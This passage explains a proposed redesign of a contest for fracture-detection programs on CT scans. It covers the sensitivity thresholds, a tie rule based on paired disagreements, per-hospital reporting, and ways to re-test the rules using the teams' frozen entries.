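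7. Two years later they repeat the contest and enter the old winner again.

To pass step 5, a program has to find 272 of the 323 fractures, or 84%, so that the lower end of its margin of error reaches 80%. If it found exactly 80%, its true sensitivity could easily be lower. The best of the seven programs in Toronto found 80% on scans without contrast, so this contest might well end without a qualified winner. The organisers could still pay for the best entry, as ARC Prize does, without calling it fit for use.

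The tie rule compares programs on the same scans. Suppose program A finds 20 fractures that B misses, and B finds 12 that A misses. A leads by 2.5 percentage points, but they share first place because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if the two were equally good.

The five-point margin applies to the three hidden hospitals combined. Each hospital would contribute only about 110 fractures, so its estimate could be off by almost nine points. The organisers should still report the hospitals separately, since a program that fails badly at one may look acceptable on average.

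The deadline for contestants has not changed, but the evaluation now takes more than a year, with most of the added time going into the validation phase. The validation phase and hiding the test hospitals are the two rules with the best evidence behind them, so the organisers should keep both if they can adopt only part of the redesign.

The organisers could also test some of the other rules with little extra work, because they have every team's frozen program. They could rank the same programs by the original log loss on a random split, check whether a different one wins, and compare the two winners on the new patients. This wouldn't work for rules that change how teams behave, such as the length of the contest or a hidden leaderboard. To test those, they would have to assign teams at random to different rules.
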